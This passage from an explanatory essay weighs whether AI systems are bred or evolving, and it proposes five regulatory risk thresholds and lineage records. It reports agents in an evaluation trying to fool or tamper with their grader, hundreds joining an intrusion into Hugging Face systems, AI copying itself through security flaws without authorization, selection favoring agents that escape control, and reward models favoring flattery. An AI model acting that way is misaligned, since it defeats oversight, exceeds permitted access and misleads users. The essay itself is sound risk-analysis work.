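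Müller and colleagues are more concerned about selection for intelligence. They argue that farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas selecting AI for cognitive ability may erode it (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). If they are right, the worrying preference is for capable models, and capability counted for more than style on Chatbot Arena. Boudry replies that chess programs now far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can write and run software.

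Lo and Zhao describe an OpenAI capability evaluation from 2026 in which roughly 1,200 such agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. Müller and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorization, but they acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, and nothing connects it to what users like in a chatbot.

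The ability to self-replicate still matters, because Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people controlling how AI systems reproduce. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects that someone will eventually release them, by accident or on purpose. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to control such agents would favor the ones best at escaping, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Boudry instead expects a long arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

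Regulators would need a way to tell when a product is moving from breeding toward uncontrolled evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that they check five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or create new instances on its own
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether these can change, for example through rewriting or further training
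- whether rewards, engagement, market performance or something similar selects among the variants
- whether the system can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or cloud services

Consumer chatbots face selection for engagement and market performance, and many now store memories and use tools. But their developers still decide which versions to copy and release.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for system prompts, reward models, merged models and other components. If developers of consumer chatbots kept such records, the records would show whether a reward model that had favored flattery in one model was also used to train the next.
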